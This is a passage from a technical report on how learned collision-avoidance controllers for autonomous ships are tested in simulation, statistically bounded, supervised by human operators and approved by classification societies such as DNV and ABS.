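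The thresholds also need scrutiny. The DNV researchers suggest 10 degrees as the smallest course change that another ship can readily see, while Müller and colleagues require 20. A controller that always turns by 15 degrees would meet the first threshold but not the second. The DNV researchers say their numbers are suggestions and may vary with the ship and the place. They plan to adjust them using recorded traffic, accident reports and interviews with navigators.

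### Recorded traffic and standard encounters

An examiner can take encounters from recorded traffic, mostly AIS broadcasts, which show the real mix of ships and routes in an area. But Bolbot et al. (2021) caution that AIS data have limitations. For instance, boats without a transmitter are missing, and most recorded encounters are easy because the officers took care to keep them that way.

Standard test sets put every product through the same situations. The best known is the set of 22 that Imazu proposed in 1987, each with one to three other ships. Patil and colleagues used it to test their controller that has no network. Pedersen and colleagues criticised it in 2023 because the ships' starting positions and speeds are fixed, even though a small change in either can completely alter what a controller does. In the situations with several ships, all of them are also due to collide at the same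 point and moment, which hardly ever happens at sea.

DNV's replacement set contains 55 situations, also with one to three other ships. The researchers chose them by studying past traffic, interviewing navigators and analysing how the COLREG rules interact. They intend the set as a quick first check, and a system that fails any of the 55 needs a software update before further tests. The set is public, so a developer could train a network on these situations. Passing is therefore very weak evidence that a learned controller can avoid collisions, unless it also passes variations that its developer has not seen.

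A free program called Ship Traffic Generator produces the variations. The examiner chooses the type of encounter, such as a crossing from starboard, and a range of speeds and bearings. The program selects a time, normally 10 to 20 minutes ahead, and calculates where the tested ship will be then. It places the other ship at or near that point and works backwards to find where that ship must start. It rejects any encounter in which the other ship would have to cross land.

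### Choosing the next test

The generator can produce any number of encounters, but most of them will be easy. Testing every combination is not practical either, because six variables with ten values each already give a million encounters. Torben and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*, use the results so far to choose the next test:

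1. Run an encounter and score it.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to all the scores so far. This is a statistical model that predicts the score of an untested encounter from those of similar ones, and calculates how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Choose the next encounter where the predicted score is low or the uncertainty is high.
4. Stop when an encounter breaks the requirement, or when the model is confident enough that none of the untested ones would.

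Suppose, with invented scores, that an examiner varies only the speed of ship B in the earlier crossing encounter. Ship A's controller scores 0.60 when B sails at 8 knots and 0.20 when B sails at 16. The examiner assumes that scores typically vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. The examiner also has to decide how similar two speeds are, and uses the standard formula

similarity = exp(−(difference in speed)² / (2 × L²))

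with L set to 4 knots. The model then gives these results:

| B's speed | Score | Standard deviation | Chance of a negative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 knots | 0.60 (tested) | 0 | 0 |
| 12 knots | 0.43 (predicted) | 0.30 | 7% |
| 16 knots | 0.20 (tested) | 0 | 0 |
| 20 knots | 0.08 (predicted) | 0.40 | 42% |

The next test should be at 20 knots, where the predicted score is lowest and the nearby test results are all on one side. If the controller passes, the examiner refits the model and continues testing until the chance of failure is below a chosen limit, such as 1 percent, at every speed.

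Torben and colleagues used the method to test the collision-avoidance system of a small, fast vessel against requirements to keep a safe distance, complete the mission and obey COLREG. The search finished in a feasible time and found failures that would have been difficult to detect by hand or by brute force.

The method's weak point is L, which the examiner chooses. If the examiner had chosen 1 knot instead of 4, the two test results would have almost no effect on the prediction at 12 knots, and the predicted chance of failure there would be 50 percent instead of 7. A large L reduces the number of tests needed because the model then assumes that similar encounters get similar scores. Pedersen and colleagues' warning about small changes suggests that this assumption can fail. For example, a controller may pass behind B at 13 knots and try to cross ahead at 12, and the score could then drop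 suddenly between two tests that both went well. The confidence at which the search stops is therefore confidence in the model's predictions, and it holds only for the variables that the examiner chose to vary. The examiner can check those predictions with little extra computation by running a few hundred random encounters after the search stops and counting how many scores fall outside the predicted range.

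### Opponents that learn

Sitorus and colleagues, from NTNU, DNV and the research institute SINTEF, use reinforcement learning to control the ships that the tested ship encounters. The learning agent steers two ships at once and earns the most reward when the tested ship collides with one of them. To keep the ships' tracks plausible, the researchers allow the agent at most five new waypoints per ship, limit how sharply each track can turn, and penalize abrupt changes of direction.

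The researchers trained the tester on 100 traffic situations from Ship Traffic Generator, and it caused a collision in 68 of them. Over five separate trainings, it averaged 66.8, compared with 65.2 for a version without memory of earlier steps, a difference that could be due to chance. In some of the remaining situations, a collision was impossible because the other ships were too slow or too far away.

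These numbers do not mean that the tested system would collide in two-thirds of encounters at sea. The researchers deliberately used a simplified system with a known weakness: it handles threats one at a time. The tester's reward also has no term for obeying COLREG, so its ships may steer towards a collision when a real crew would turn away. Müller and colleagues avoided this problem by making the other ship follow the rules. An examiner who uses a learned opponent should check whether a competent officer could have prevented each collision.

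| Source of encounters | Main strength | Main weakness | Does it give a failure rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | Realistic mix of ships | Few dangerous encounters, and ships that cannot react | Yes, for those waters |
| Standard set | Same test for every product | Small, fixed and public | No |
| Random generator | Unlimited supply | Mostly easy encounters | Yes, for the mix it generates |
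| Gaussian process | Finds weak spots in few runs | Assumes similar encounters score alike | Not directly |
| Learned opponent | Responds to what the controller does | May behave as no real ship would | No |

### What a clean record proves

Bolbot, Gkerekos and colleagues, in *Automatic traffic scenarios generation for autonomous ships collision avoidance system testing*, point out that trust in test results depends on how many scenarios the examiner runs and how well they cover the possibilities. For random tests, the formula used for the harbour ferry's dockings shows the effect of the number. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of n clean encounters at a failure rate of p, to 5 percent gives

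p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 95 percent confidence, then, the failure rate after n clean encounters is no higher than about 3/n. This is why 3,000 clean dockings supported a rate of one in 1,000 for the harbour ferry. They would not support one in 2,000. A single failure in 3,000 runs weakens the claim to about one in 630.

Serious collisions are much rarer than that. Suppose a ship has 2,000 encounters a year that call for a decision, and the Administration accepts one collision in 100 years of sailing, or one in 200,000 encounters. (Both figures are invented.)

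| Failure rate to rule out | Clean encounters needed | Equivalent time at sea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15 years |
| 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 | 300 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1,500 years |

No sea trial lasts 300 years, but a computer with 64 processors, each simulating a 20-minute encounter 100 times faster than real time, could finish 600,000 encounters in about 31 hours. Computing time is therefore seldom the obstacle. It is harder to determine whether those encounters are the right ones to test.

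The encounters have to be independent. Running one encounter 3,000 times in a simulator without random variation counts as one test, and 3,000 slight variations of it do not count as many more. Runs in which no other ship came near do not count either, which excludes most of the runs behind Müller and colleagues' baseline.

The bound also holds only for the mix of encounters that the examiner sampled. Suppose a controller handles merchant ships perfectly but fails in one of every ten encounters with fishing boats that stop suddenly. In the ship's real waters, such boats make up 5 percent of encounters, so the true failure rate is one in 200. If the generator includes them in only 0.1 percent of its encounters, the controller has a 74 percent chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. The examiner would then conclude that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, when it is five times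 that.

A better plan is to test each type of encounter separately and then weight the results by how common each type is at sea. If fishing boats that stop suddenly make up 5 percent of encounters, 3,000 clean runs with them alone limit their contribution to the overall failure rate to 0.05 × 1/1,000, or one in 20,000. Testers can then run more of the difficult encounters without distorting the overall rate. The method still covers only the types of encounter that someone has thought to include. Pedersen and colleagues expect some situations to appear only after 100 or even 1,000 years of operation, and nobody has recordings of those.

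For the same reason, an examiner cannot apply the 3/n bound to encounters chosen by a Gaussian process or a learned opponent. Both methods deliberately search for failures. A search that finds none is encouraging, but the examiner must combine it with a random sample to state a failure rate.

### Errors in the simulator

Simulated encounters are evidence about the real ship only if the simulator is accurate. Pedersen and colleagues write that real-life testing is still necessary to confirm simulation results, and under the IMO's code, simulation cannot replace full-scale tests. DNV also says that real-life testing alone cannot provide enough assurance. It has run a case from its SEAOPS project in what it calls its Simulation Trust Center.

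The basic check of a simulator is to perform the same manoeuvres at sea and in simulation. The crew makes a full turning circle, an emergency stop and a series of zigzags, and the engineers compare the tracks. They can also feed the recorded rudder and engine commands into the simulator and measure how far the simulated ship drifts from the real one. To check the simulated sensors, they can sail past buoys and small boats at known positions and compare the real detections with the simulated ones.

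How accurate the simulator must be depends on the encounter. In the earlier crossing encounter, ship A turns 30 degrees after five minutes and passes B at 1.1 nautical miles. If the real ship responds a minute later than the simulated one, A passes about 135 metres closer, which hardly matters. But if A turns only three minutes before the ships would meet, the simulator predicts a distance of about 400 metres, and the same delay reduces it by a third. The simulator therefore has to be most accurate in close encounters, which are also the ones too dangerous to stage with real ships. An examiner can allow for a measured error by requiring A to clear B by an extra 135 metres in every simulated run.

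The simulated behaviour of other ships is harder to validate than that of the controlled ship. A turning trial cannot show whether the officer of an oncoming ship will turn to port in a panic. *Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships* partly checks the controlled ship's behaviour. In addition to testing the controller with temporal logic and Gaussian processes, the study compared its behaviour with data from a crewed ship on two coastal routes and found similar speeds and manoeuvres. This makes the controller's ordinary behaviour credible, but two uneventful voyages cannot validate a simulated near-collision.

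### An audit for the German authorities

The German Federal Maritime and Hydrographic Agency commissioned a study of how it could approve AI on semi-autonomous ships. *VerifAI*, the resulting study by Koch, Stach and colleagues for the Fraunhofer research organisation, was presented to the agency in 2022. It concludes that none of the EU's existing procedures for marine equipment, such as examining a sample product or inspecting the factory's quality controls, can establish whether a learned system works, and it proposes a new procedure, "module K", for the AI parts.

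The audit asks whether a system works, not how. Koch and colleagues give two reasons for treating it as a black box: manufacturers want to protect their technology, and the agency could not keep up with a separate method for every type of network. The audit covers only frozen models and runs as follows:

1. The manufacturer divides the system into modules with clear inputs and outputs, and states the conditions in which each should work.
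2. The manufacturer proposes measures of performance and pass marks, and the agency evaluates them.
3. The agency obtains test data that the manufacturer did not use in development. It may alter existing data or generate new data, and checks samples with the manufacturer for misunderstandings.
4. The agency runs each module on the data. It also checks that the module stays inactive outside its stated conditions.
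5. The agency decides which events, or how much time, will trigger a new audit.

The third step is the study's best contribution, because an outside body that holds its own test data can detect a network that has merely memorised its training examples. The second step is weaker, because the audit can confirm a manufacturer's claim without establishing whether that level of performance is safe. In the study's example, the manufacturer of an invented camera system claims that it recognises 95 percent of cargo ships in daylight and clear weather. A sample table shows the system finding 980 of 984 ships, but it could have missed 49 and still passed.

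The example is also a perception system. To test a steering policy, the agency would need to hold back whole encounters instead of images, and would need a simulator to run them in. It would also need to test the complete system, because modules that pass their own tests can still fail when combined.

### Testing a retrained network

Retraining a network invalidates its earlier scores and any Gaussian process fitted to them. The sea trials of the hull and sensors are still valid, as are the scoring formulas and the encounter generator.

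The usual first step in checking an update is a regression test, which repeats old encounters to see whether anything has become worse. Pedersen and colleagues include a test log in their test bench so that the operator can rerun every logged test before installing an update on board. Nobody could recreate the same traffic, wind and waves at sea. Koch and colleagues likewise require that a network retrained to recognise new objects, such as buoys, be shown to still recognise everything it recognised before.

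A regression test can still make a system look safer than it is. Sitorus and colleagues changed the system they were testing so that it avoided other ships by turning to port instead of starboard. The tester, which they had trained against the old version, then caused collisions in only 19 of 100 situations, down from 68. After they trained the tester further against both versions, it caused collisions in 55. Most of the apparent improvement came from using a tester that had learned the weaknesses of a different system. The same can happen with a saved list of difficult encounters, particularly if the developer has used that list to retrain the network.

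For the 3/n bound, n therefore has to restart at zero and count only new encounters. The bound also assumes a single attempt. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a network, each of which fails in one encounter per 1,000, and tests each on 3,000 new encounters. Each version has a 5 percent chance of a clean record, but the chance that at least one of the 20 gets one is about 64 percent. If the developer submits that version without mentioning the others, its record looks like strong evidence even though it is mostly luck. An approver can prevent this by generating the final encounters itself after the developer has submitted a frozen network, and by counting the versions the developer submits.

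## Human supervisors: explanations and taking over control

Simulation will not find every encounter that a learned controller gets wrong, so the safety case for an autonomous ship usually also relies on a person who can step in. The IMO's code calls for this person to have ample time and enough information. Only a few experiments have tested whether that is realistic.

### An AI that knows when to ask

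Murray and colleagues consider it infeasible to guarantee performance in every possible situation. They propose that the network alert an operator when it cannot handle a situation, and argue that this changes what an applicant has to prove. The applicant would instead show that the system recognises such situations and alerts an operator in time, and that the operator can then take control. If no handover is possible, the ship should go into a minimum-risk condition, much like the code's fallback state.

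Some triggers for human takeover can be simple conditions, such as heavy traffic or an encounter with more than two ships. Detecting uncertainty in a network's perception is harder. This uncertainty can come from noise in the data, such as a blurred image, or from a lack of similar training examples, which more data would fix.

The paper suggests estimating the second kind with Monte Carlo dropout. The computer runs the network several times on the same image, each time leaving out a random selection of its weights, and compares the answers. With invented numbers, the estimated probability that an object is a boat might look like this:

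| Object | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorboat in clear weather | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Kayak in evening glare | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The five runs give widely different answers for the kayak, so the system would call the operator. But the runs all rely on the same training, so they can also agree on a wrong answer. The method works less well for a steering policy than for perception. If the runs propose turns of 20, 30 and 40 degrees, the network may be unreliable in that situation, or all three turns may be acceptable.

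The uncertainty measure also has to be *calibrated*, meaning that the network is right about 90 percent of the time when it is 90 percent confident. Someone must still choose how much uncertainty triggers an alarm. Suppose a ship has 2,000 encounters a year and its software would mishandle 20 of them. An alarm that catches 18 of those 20, and also sounds in 5 percent of the others, gives the operator 117 alerts a year, 99 of them unnecessary, and misses two bad decisions. A more sensitive alarm might catch those two, but it would also produce more false alarms, and the operator would come to expect that alerts are not serious.

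Murray and colleagues ran no experiment, but they recommend extensive tests of whether a system can identify its limits. Such tests require a sample of failures. Even if an alarm sounds in all of 30 randomly sampled failures, it could still miss up to about 10 percent of failures overall (by the 3/n rule, at 95 percent confidence).

### A time budget for one crossing

In the earlier crossing encounter, ships A and B each sail at 12 knots and would meet after 20 minutes. Suppose A's software asks an operator ashore for help, under these assumptions:

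- The ships have to pass at least half a nautical mile apart.
- The operator needs three minutes to understand the situation, and one more to choose a turn and check that it does not endanger a third ship.
- Entering the command and sending it to the ship takes 30 seconds.
- The ship needs a minute to respond, and sails straight on until then.

The table shows how many minutes remain before the ships would have met if the alert comes at the last possible moment.

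| Event | 30-degree turn | 60-degree turn |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 12.3 | 9.0 |
| Operator understands the situation | 9.3 | 6.0 |
| Operator has chosen the turn | 8.3 | 5.0 |
| Command reaches the ship | 7.8 | 4.5 |
| Ship is on its new course | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Ships are closest, half a mile apart | 1.4 | 1.3 |

For the 30-degree turn, the software has to detect that it needs help while B is still 3.5 nautical miles away. If it relies on a camera that can only pick out ships within 1.5 nautical miles, the alert will come 5.3 minutes before the ships would meet, but A needs 5.5 minutes just to get onto a new course. An operator who first notices the problem three minutes before the ships would meet cannot complete the turn in time.

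The three minutes for understanding the situation come from *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 47 master mariners. It treated an ordinary ship as an autonomous system that occasionally calls its captain to the bridge. The captains estimated that in an emergency they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and be ready to decide. Nine said five minutes, and the longest answer was ten. If a captain needed ten minutes, the alert for a 30-degree turn would have to come 19.3 minutes ahead, almost as soon as the encounter begins. More experienced captains did not report shorter times.

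These figures are the captains' recollections, and they include the walk to the bridge. A remote operator is probably already at the console, but would have to start with only messages and alarms, without the captain's best source of information, the officer on watch. In the most stressful calls the captains remembered, the officer's handover was fully effective in 27 of 37 cases, while the bridge's messages and alarms were effective in only 18.

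### Takeovers in a simulator

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested much shorter warnings. Each of their 32 participants dealt with two simulated incidents. In the first, the automation detected a critical event and handed over control. In the second, the participant had to notice the event and take over. The researchers varied five conditions:

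| Condition | Variants | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse with less time |
| Vessels supervised | One or three | Worse with three |
| Decision support | With or without | Worse without |
| Monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | More or less boredom, but only minor effects on performance |
| Background | Gamers or navigators | Neither group did better overall |

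The finding on boredom is encouraging, but half an hour is short compared with a watch of several hours. The sample is also small, so even if all 64 interventions had succeeded, an approver using the 3/n rule could only rule out human failure rates above about 5 percent.

What operators can see also affects their decisions. In their review of 100 studies, Zhang and colleagues describe a bridge-simulator study by Adnan, Wang and Perera that compared radar alone with radar plus a camera with a limited field of view. With the camera, the operator manoeuvred more cautiously, slowing down before turning sharply, and said a full view from the bridge would have allowed an earlier assessment. An applicant who measures takeover times should therefore use the same screens, camera angles and transmission delays that operators will have in service.

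### Does showing the reasoning help?

In the most relevant experiment on explanations, 34 navigators interpreted information from a system that avoids collisions and groundings by itself (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*). According to van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, showing the system's reasoning affected the navigators' task performance and their situation awareness, which means knowing what is around the ship, what it means and what will probably happen next. It did not affect their mental workload, although a common worry is that explanations overload people who are already busy. The thesis concludes that such transparency is an important prerequisite for effective supervision.

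Other results are mixed. Zhang and colleagues report that voice prompts improved beginners' situation awareness and decisions in a simulator, but that extra layers of explanation on a display do not consistently improve awareness. In *Decision transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration*, Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023) gave seven final-year deck officer students a suggested route with almost no explanation, to see whether they could understand the suggestion from the situation itself. The review concludes from this study that a system should also explain how it arrived at its picture of the traffic and make alternative manoeuvres easy to carry out.

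Across the studies in the review, explanations improve understanding more consistently than they improve trust. This isn't necessarily a failure, because an operator who gets a good explanation of a bad decision should trust the software less.

### Showing which ship the controller is avoiding

A supervisor who sees a ship turn will want to know why. Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2024), in *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance*, built a controller that can show this. The explanation comes from parts of the controller itself, rather than from a surrogate model that imitates the finished network from outside.

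The controller has an actor, which is the policy that chooses the rudder angle, and a critic, whose estimate of the future reward after a given action is called the Q-value. Yoshioka and Hashimoto split the critic so that it scores the route and each other ship separately, and the Q-value is the sum of these scores. To find the purpose of a turn, the program compares each score with what it would be if the ship sailed straight on. With invented numbers:

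| Part of the Q-value | Straight on | Turn right | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress towards the waypoint | 8.0 | 7.4 | −0.6 |
| Ship B, crossing from the right | −3.0 | −1.2 | +1.8 |
| Ship C, overtaking on the left | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Total | 4.8 | 6.0 | +1.2 |

The ship gives up some progress to avoid B, and C does not affect the decision. In one of the paper's simulated encounters, the gain for collision avoidance rose as the ship turned right after 600 seconds. At 750 seconds the gain for the waypoint rose instead, and the ship turned left to resume its route.

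Yoshioka and Hashimoto point out that such gains may not reflect why the controller steers as it does, so they added a second measure. An *attention* mechanism in the actor gives each ship a weight, and ships with larger weights have more influence on the rudder. The weights must add up to 1, so a harmless ship can receive nearly all the weight once the dangerous ones have passed. They therefore multiply each ship's weight by its danger score from the critic. If C's weight rises to 0.95 after B has gone, the result is only 0.95 × −0.2 = −0.19, and the display can leave C in the background.

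The paper trains and tests the controller in simulation, with up to six other ships around a 340-metre vessel. In the encounters shown, the controller kept the other ships out of a zone around its own, but the paper gives no failure rate. In the one encounter where the paper compares the two measures of intention, both rose at around 600 seconds but followed different trends between 200 and 500 seconds, and nobody has established which was right. No seafarers took part, so the paper's claim that they can understand the system is still a hypothesis.

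The method also can't show supervisors everything they need to know. The reward contains no COLREG rules, so the display can show that A is avoiding B but not that A has identified itself as the vessel that has to give way. And the danger scores come from the critic that trained the actor. If the critic underestimates the danger from a fishing boat, the actor will probably ignore the boat and the display will show it as harmless. An alert operator could still benefit from the display, because a dangerous boat marked as harmless is a clear reason to take over.

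### Who is in control?

Mode confusion occurs when a person is wrong about what the automation is doing or who is steering. Zhang and colleagues divide remote work into supervision, in which the operator watches and decides whether to take over, and remote control, in which the operator steers. Errors in switching between the two include taking over unnecessarily, taking over at the wrong time and failing to take over.

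In *Who will be first*, Rodseth (2022) proposes a strict rule that people and automation can both control the ship, but only one at a time. In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe (2023) suggests a joystick with a button that suspends automatic control, so that the operator takes over deliberately. Porathe adds that the automation should never hand the ship to an unprepared operator.

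Together, these rules create a problem for Murray and colleagues' proposal. The automation has to keep steering until the operator accepts control, even though it has just reported that it can't handle the situation. The ship therefore needs a simpler way to operate in the meantime, such as slowing down under a conventional fallback routine.

That routine can be dangerous too. In March 2019, the cruise ship *Viking Sky* lost all propulsion in a storm off the Norwegian coast with 1,373 people on board. According to Porathe's reconstruction, based on an interim accident report, the ship's diesel generators shut down automatically to prevent damage from low oil pressure, and the crew had no chance to postpone the shutdown. The ship came within about a ship's length of running aground. Porathe's proposed alarm display would show what the automation is about to do, a countdown to that action,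 and alternatives the operator can choose with a click.

### Trusting the screen too much

Over-reliance is harder to prevent through design. Zhang and colleagues describe simulator exercises by Misas and colleagues in which 82.5 percent of cadets and 66.6 percent of experienced navigators reported only slight trust in the automation. Many still trusted compromised systems in the first simulations, partly because trainees rarely question a simulator that their instructor has set up. Questionnaire answers about trust are therefore weak evidence of how people will behave at a console.

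The usual response is to train supervisors with planted faults and frequent emergency drills. An approver can score the results by counting how often trainees rejected bad advice and how often they rejected good advice. Both counts are needed because an operator who overrides everything would catch every fault.

### Six ships at once

Shipping companies save little if every uncrewed ship needs its own operator ashore. Under one concept in the review, one operator supervises six ships on the open sea, spending ten minutes an hour on each. Each ship goes unwatched for 50 minutes at a time, longer than the entire 20-minute crossing encounter between A and B. The operator would depend almost entirely on alerts, yet the review finds that current displays make it hard to monitor even one uncrewed ship effectively.

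Alerts can also coincide. If each of the six ships calls for help twice a day and each call takes 15 minutes, another ship would call during about 10 percent of those calls, or about once a day. Overlaps would be more frequent if a storm affects several ships at once.

Porathe proposes scheduling operators at different *readiness levels*, each with a maximum response time, and giving the automation the current level. An operator watching one ship in a narrow channel might have to respond within seconds, and one watching six ships in mid-ocean within minutes. The automation could then alert the operator earlier, or slow the ship in advance, when the operator needs longer to respond. This only works if the software can predict trouble that far ahead.

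### Explanations for minutes and for months

A supervisor with nine minutes has time for only a few facts: which ships the software has detected, which one it is avoiding and under which rule, the vessel's planned path, and how long the supervisor has to change it. A list of how much each input contributed to a rudder command would not help. As on the harbour ferry, the supervisor also needs a camera or radar picture that does not pass through the same network. If that picture shows a boat that the software's does not, the supervisor has enough reason to act without knowing the cause.

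An approver has months to assess a controller, but a good explanation of one manoeuvre helps little because the next one may be different. Attributions, surrogate models and reward formulas are more useful for approval because they can point to types of encounter that need more tests. The approver also has to treat the operator and the display as part of the system, and test them with both orderly handovers and failures that trigger no alert.

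In the earlier invented example, the ship's alarm catches 18 of the 20 encounters that its software would mishandle each year. If operators fail in 5 percent of takeovers, they will fail in about one of those 18. Adding the two that the alarm misses leaves about three encounters a year for a safety filter or another independent layer to handle.

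## Systems put forward for approval, and which parts of them are learned

Classification societies and governments have accepted several autonomous navigation systems since 2025, and some now steer ships in commercial service. The decisions range from a favourable opinion on a design to a certificate for a passenger ferry. Approvers and suppliers publish little about the software, so outsiders often can't tell which parts are learned.

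### What an approval in principle establishes

In November 2026, DNV gave approval in principle under its AROS rules to AUTONOMAST, a kit supplied by Singapore's ST Engineering for converting crewed vessels into uncrewed ones. *ST Engineering's AUTONOMAST Secures DNV Approval in Principle* (Ozberk, 2026) reports that the assessment covered remote supervision, fallback behaviour, fault management and how operators and software work together. According to the company, the approval confirms that the design is feasible and that there is no significant technical barrier to building it.

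The kit combines radar with a 360-degree camera view. It can avoid obstacles under COLREG and berth a vessel by itself, while an operator supervises over a radio or satellite link.

The approval covers the kit, not the ships that carry it. By 2024, ST Engineering had fitted AUTONOMAST to vessels that stop and turn very differently, from 15-metre boats to roll-on/roll-off ships. Ozberk warns against treating the approval as permission to use the kit on every platform and for every mission. The owner of a converted ship would still need a concept of operations, tests on that ship and a decision by the Administration.

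The main public evidence about performance is a 2024 report of more than 10,000 hours of trials in the busy Singapore Strait. If there were no collisions in 10,000 hours, the 3/n rule would support a collision rate below about one in 3,300 hours, which still allows up to 2.6 collisions a year for a vessel sailing continuously. The trials also go back to 2008, so the hours probably cover many versions of the software. Operators may also have stepped in to prevent collisions.

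An earlier case shows how much work can remain after an approval in principle. In March 2022, Bureau Veritas and the Japanese classification society ClassNK approved in principle APExS-auto, a framework for fully autonomous ships from companies in the Japanese shipping group NYK. According to NYK's *Fully Autonomous Ship Framework Obtains AiP from Classification Societies* (2022), the societies reviewed the framework's safety and certified the concept design. Bureau Veritas (2022) noted that development was still under way, and Japan certified its first autonomous ship almost four years later.

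A developer may receive approval in principle before training the network that will steer the ship. In that case, the classification society can assess the plan for testing the network, but not the results.

More such approvals are likely. Naval Today's *DNV, Fassmer link up on autonomous naval vessels* (2026) describes an agreement between DNV and the German shipbuilder Fassmer aimed at an approval in principle for a complete vessel design under AROS. The two plan to develop and classify the vessels jointly, so DNV could be assessing a design it helped develop.

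### A type approval with an officer on watch

HiNAS Control has gone further through DNV's process. Its supplier, Avikus, belongs to the Korean shipbuilding group HD Hyundai. The approval took several steps:

- In 2023, DNV verified the design, and the Liberian ship registry gave an approval in principle.
- In 2024, the test phase began, as DNV's *SMM 2024* reports.
- In June 2025, DNV certified that the design follows the 2021 edition of its guideline on decision support, collision avoidance and navigation, according to Avikus (2025).
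- In April 2026, DNV issued a type approval.

Avikus says that DNV checked the system's alarms, its displays and how well it controls the ship, and that shipyards can now install it without further verification. The exemption can only apply to the product itself, because someone still has to check that the settings suit each hull.

The human role in HiNAS Control is not entirely clear. DNV calls it a decision support system, which under AROS means people decide whether to act on the software's advice. But ABS (2025), which reviewed an installation under its own rules, says the system automatically controls steering and engine speed to follow a route and avoid collisions. Both descriptions could be right if an officer must accept each avoiding manoeuvre before the system carries it out. If the system acts first and the officer can only cancel, it is closer to supervised autonomy.

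HiNAS Control could also produce much better evidence than any sea trial. Avikus has taken more than 500 orders. If 500 ships each had 2,000 encounters a year, the figure used earlier for a single ship, they would reach 600,000 in about seven months. That many encounters without a collision would be needed to support a rate of one collision in 200,000. But a bad manoeuvre that an officer corrects does not appear in the collision statistics. Avikus would need to log what the software proposed, what the officer did and which version was running, and count each correction as a possible failure.

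### Leaving the bridge empty in mid-ocean

In June 2026, Avikus, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, Polaris Shipping and ABS agreed to study a *conditional unmanned bridge* for one of Polaris's 325,000-tonne ore carriers, which spend much of their time on the open ocean. According to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026), the crew would leave the bridge only under defined low-risk conditions and would otherwise keep watch as usual.

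Polaris will supply operating data, including how long its crews take to respond. Avikus will define how the navigation system should work, and the shipyard will identify changes to the ship. ABS will review the safety of the concept and look for gaps between it and current rules. The work will result in a technical publication, so the agreement does not authorize any ship to operate with an empty bridge.

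The response times could be the study's most useful result, because the IMO's code calls for "ample time" without giving a number. In the survey described in the previous section, master mariners needed about three minutes on average to reach the bridge and be ready to decide, and one needed ten. Two ships heading towards each other at 14 knots each close 4.7 nautical miles in ten minutes. Radar can normally detect a large ship well beyond that distance, but it may pick up a small wooden or fibreglass boat too late for an officer asleep below to respond. The study therefore has to define low risk by what the sensors might miss as well as by how much traffic they show.

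The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* notes that Avikus already has a type approval from DNV. This gives the study a head start, but DNV approved a system that supports an officer on the bridge, so the approval is not evidence that the software can operate with nobody there.

### What ABS asks of learned software

ABS has published requirements for unmanned surface vessels of less than 500 gross tons that normally sail without crew or passengers, the shipping news site gCaptain reported on 2 December 2026 (Schuler, 2026). Owners of vessels under 24 metres can choose between classification and a certificate from an independent third party. ABS had already classed at least one such vessel, the 20-metre *Saildrone Surveyor*, in August 2025 (ABS, 2025).

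The new requirements set goals for the autonomous functions and for safe fallback, and let the builder choose how to meet them. The detailed software rules are in ABS's *Requirements for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions* (2024). Under that document, ABS reviews fully unmanned vessels case by case and may not apply every clause to them, but the document is still the best guide to what ABS expects of a neural network. Its requirements are mandatory for ABS-classed ships with permanently installed autonomous functions, whereas the machine learning guidance from DNV and Bureau Veritas is voluntary.

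ABS sets a risk level for each function from the consequences of a failure and the amount of human supervision. Each level adds to the one before:

| Risk level | Main requirements for a learned model |
|---|---|
| Low | Documented data sources and quality checks, independent training and test data, acceptance criteria set in advance, evaluation results, and the final model parameters |
| Medium | Records of each version, a controlled procedure for updates, monitoring in service, and defined triggers for retraining |
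| High | A risk assessment of the model, simulations that are as comprehensive as possible, trials that include damaged sensors, and an operating envelope with automatic monitoring |

Some of these requirements fit perception better than control. The developer has to report how far the model's predictions deviate from the actual values, but steering commands have no actual values to compare against. Test data should also have similar statistical properties to the training data, so unfamiliar encounters have to come from the simulations at the high level.

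Keeping a copy of the submitted parameters would allow ABS to confirm that the network on the ship is the one it assessed, and to rerun the tests. No reviewer could predict a network's behaviour by reading its parameters.

The clause on the operating envelope is probably the most valuable one for a learned controller. The envelope has to cover "reasonable decisions and actions" as well as weather and input data, and a departure from it must trigger an alert and a response, such as a fail-safe action or a handover. For ship A in the earlier crossing encounter, the envelope might exclude any turn to port while B is crossing from starboard. A monitor could then catch such a turn even if every input was within its limits, but it would not catch a 10-degree turn to starboard when 30 degrees was needed.

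The document also requires that the operator be able to regain control at all times, and that the developer assess what would happen if an attempt to do so failed. It requires both simulation and physical tests for medium- and high-risk functions, but does not specify a number of tests or a maximum failure rate.

### Japan's certified ships

Japan has gone furthest in certifying autonomous navigation on ordinary merchant ships. The Nippon Foundation, a charity, launched the MEGURI2040 programme in 2020, and the programme's current stage includes four ships. NYK (2026) reports that the 65-metre passenger ferry *Olympia Dream Seto* passed the national ship inspection in December 2025 and became Japan's first certified autonomous ship. The IMO's code excludes passenger ships and was not yet in effect, so Japan used its own standards.

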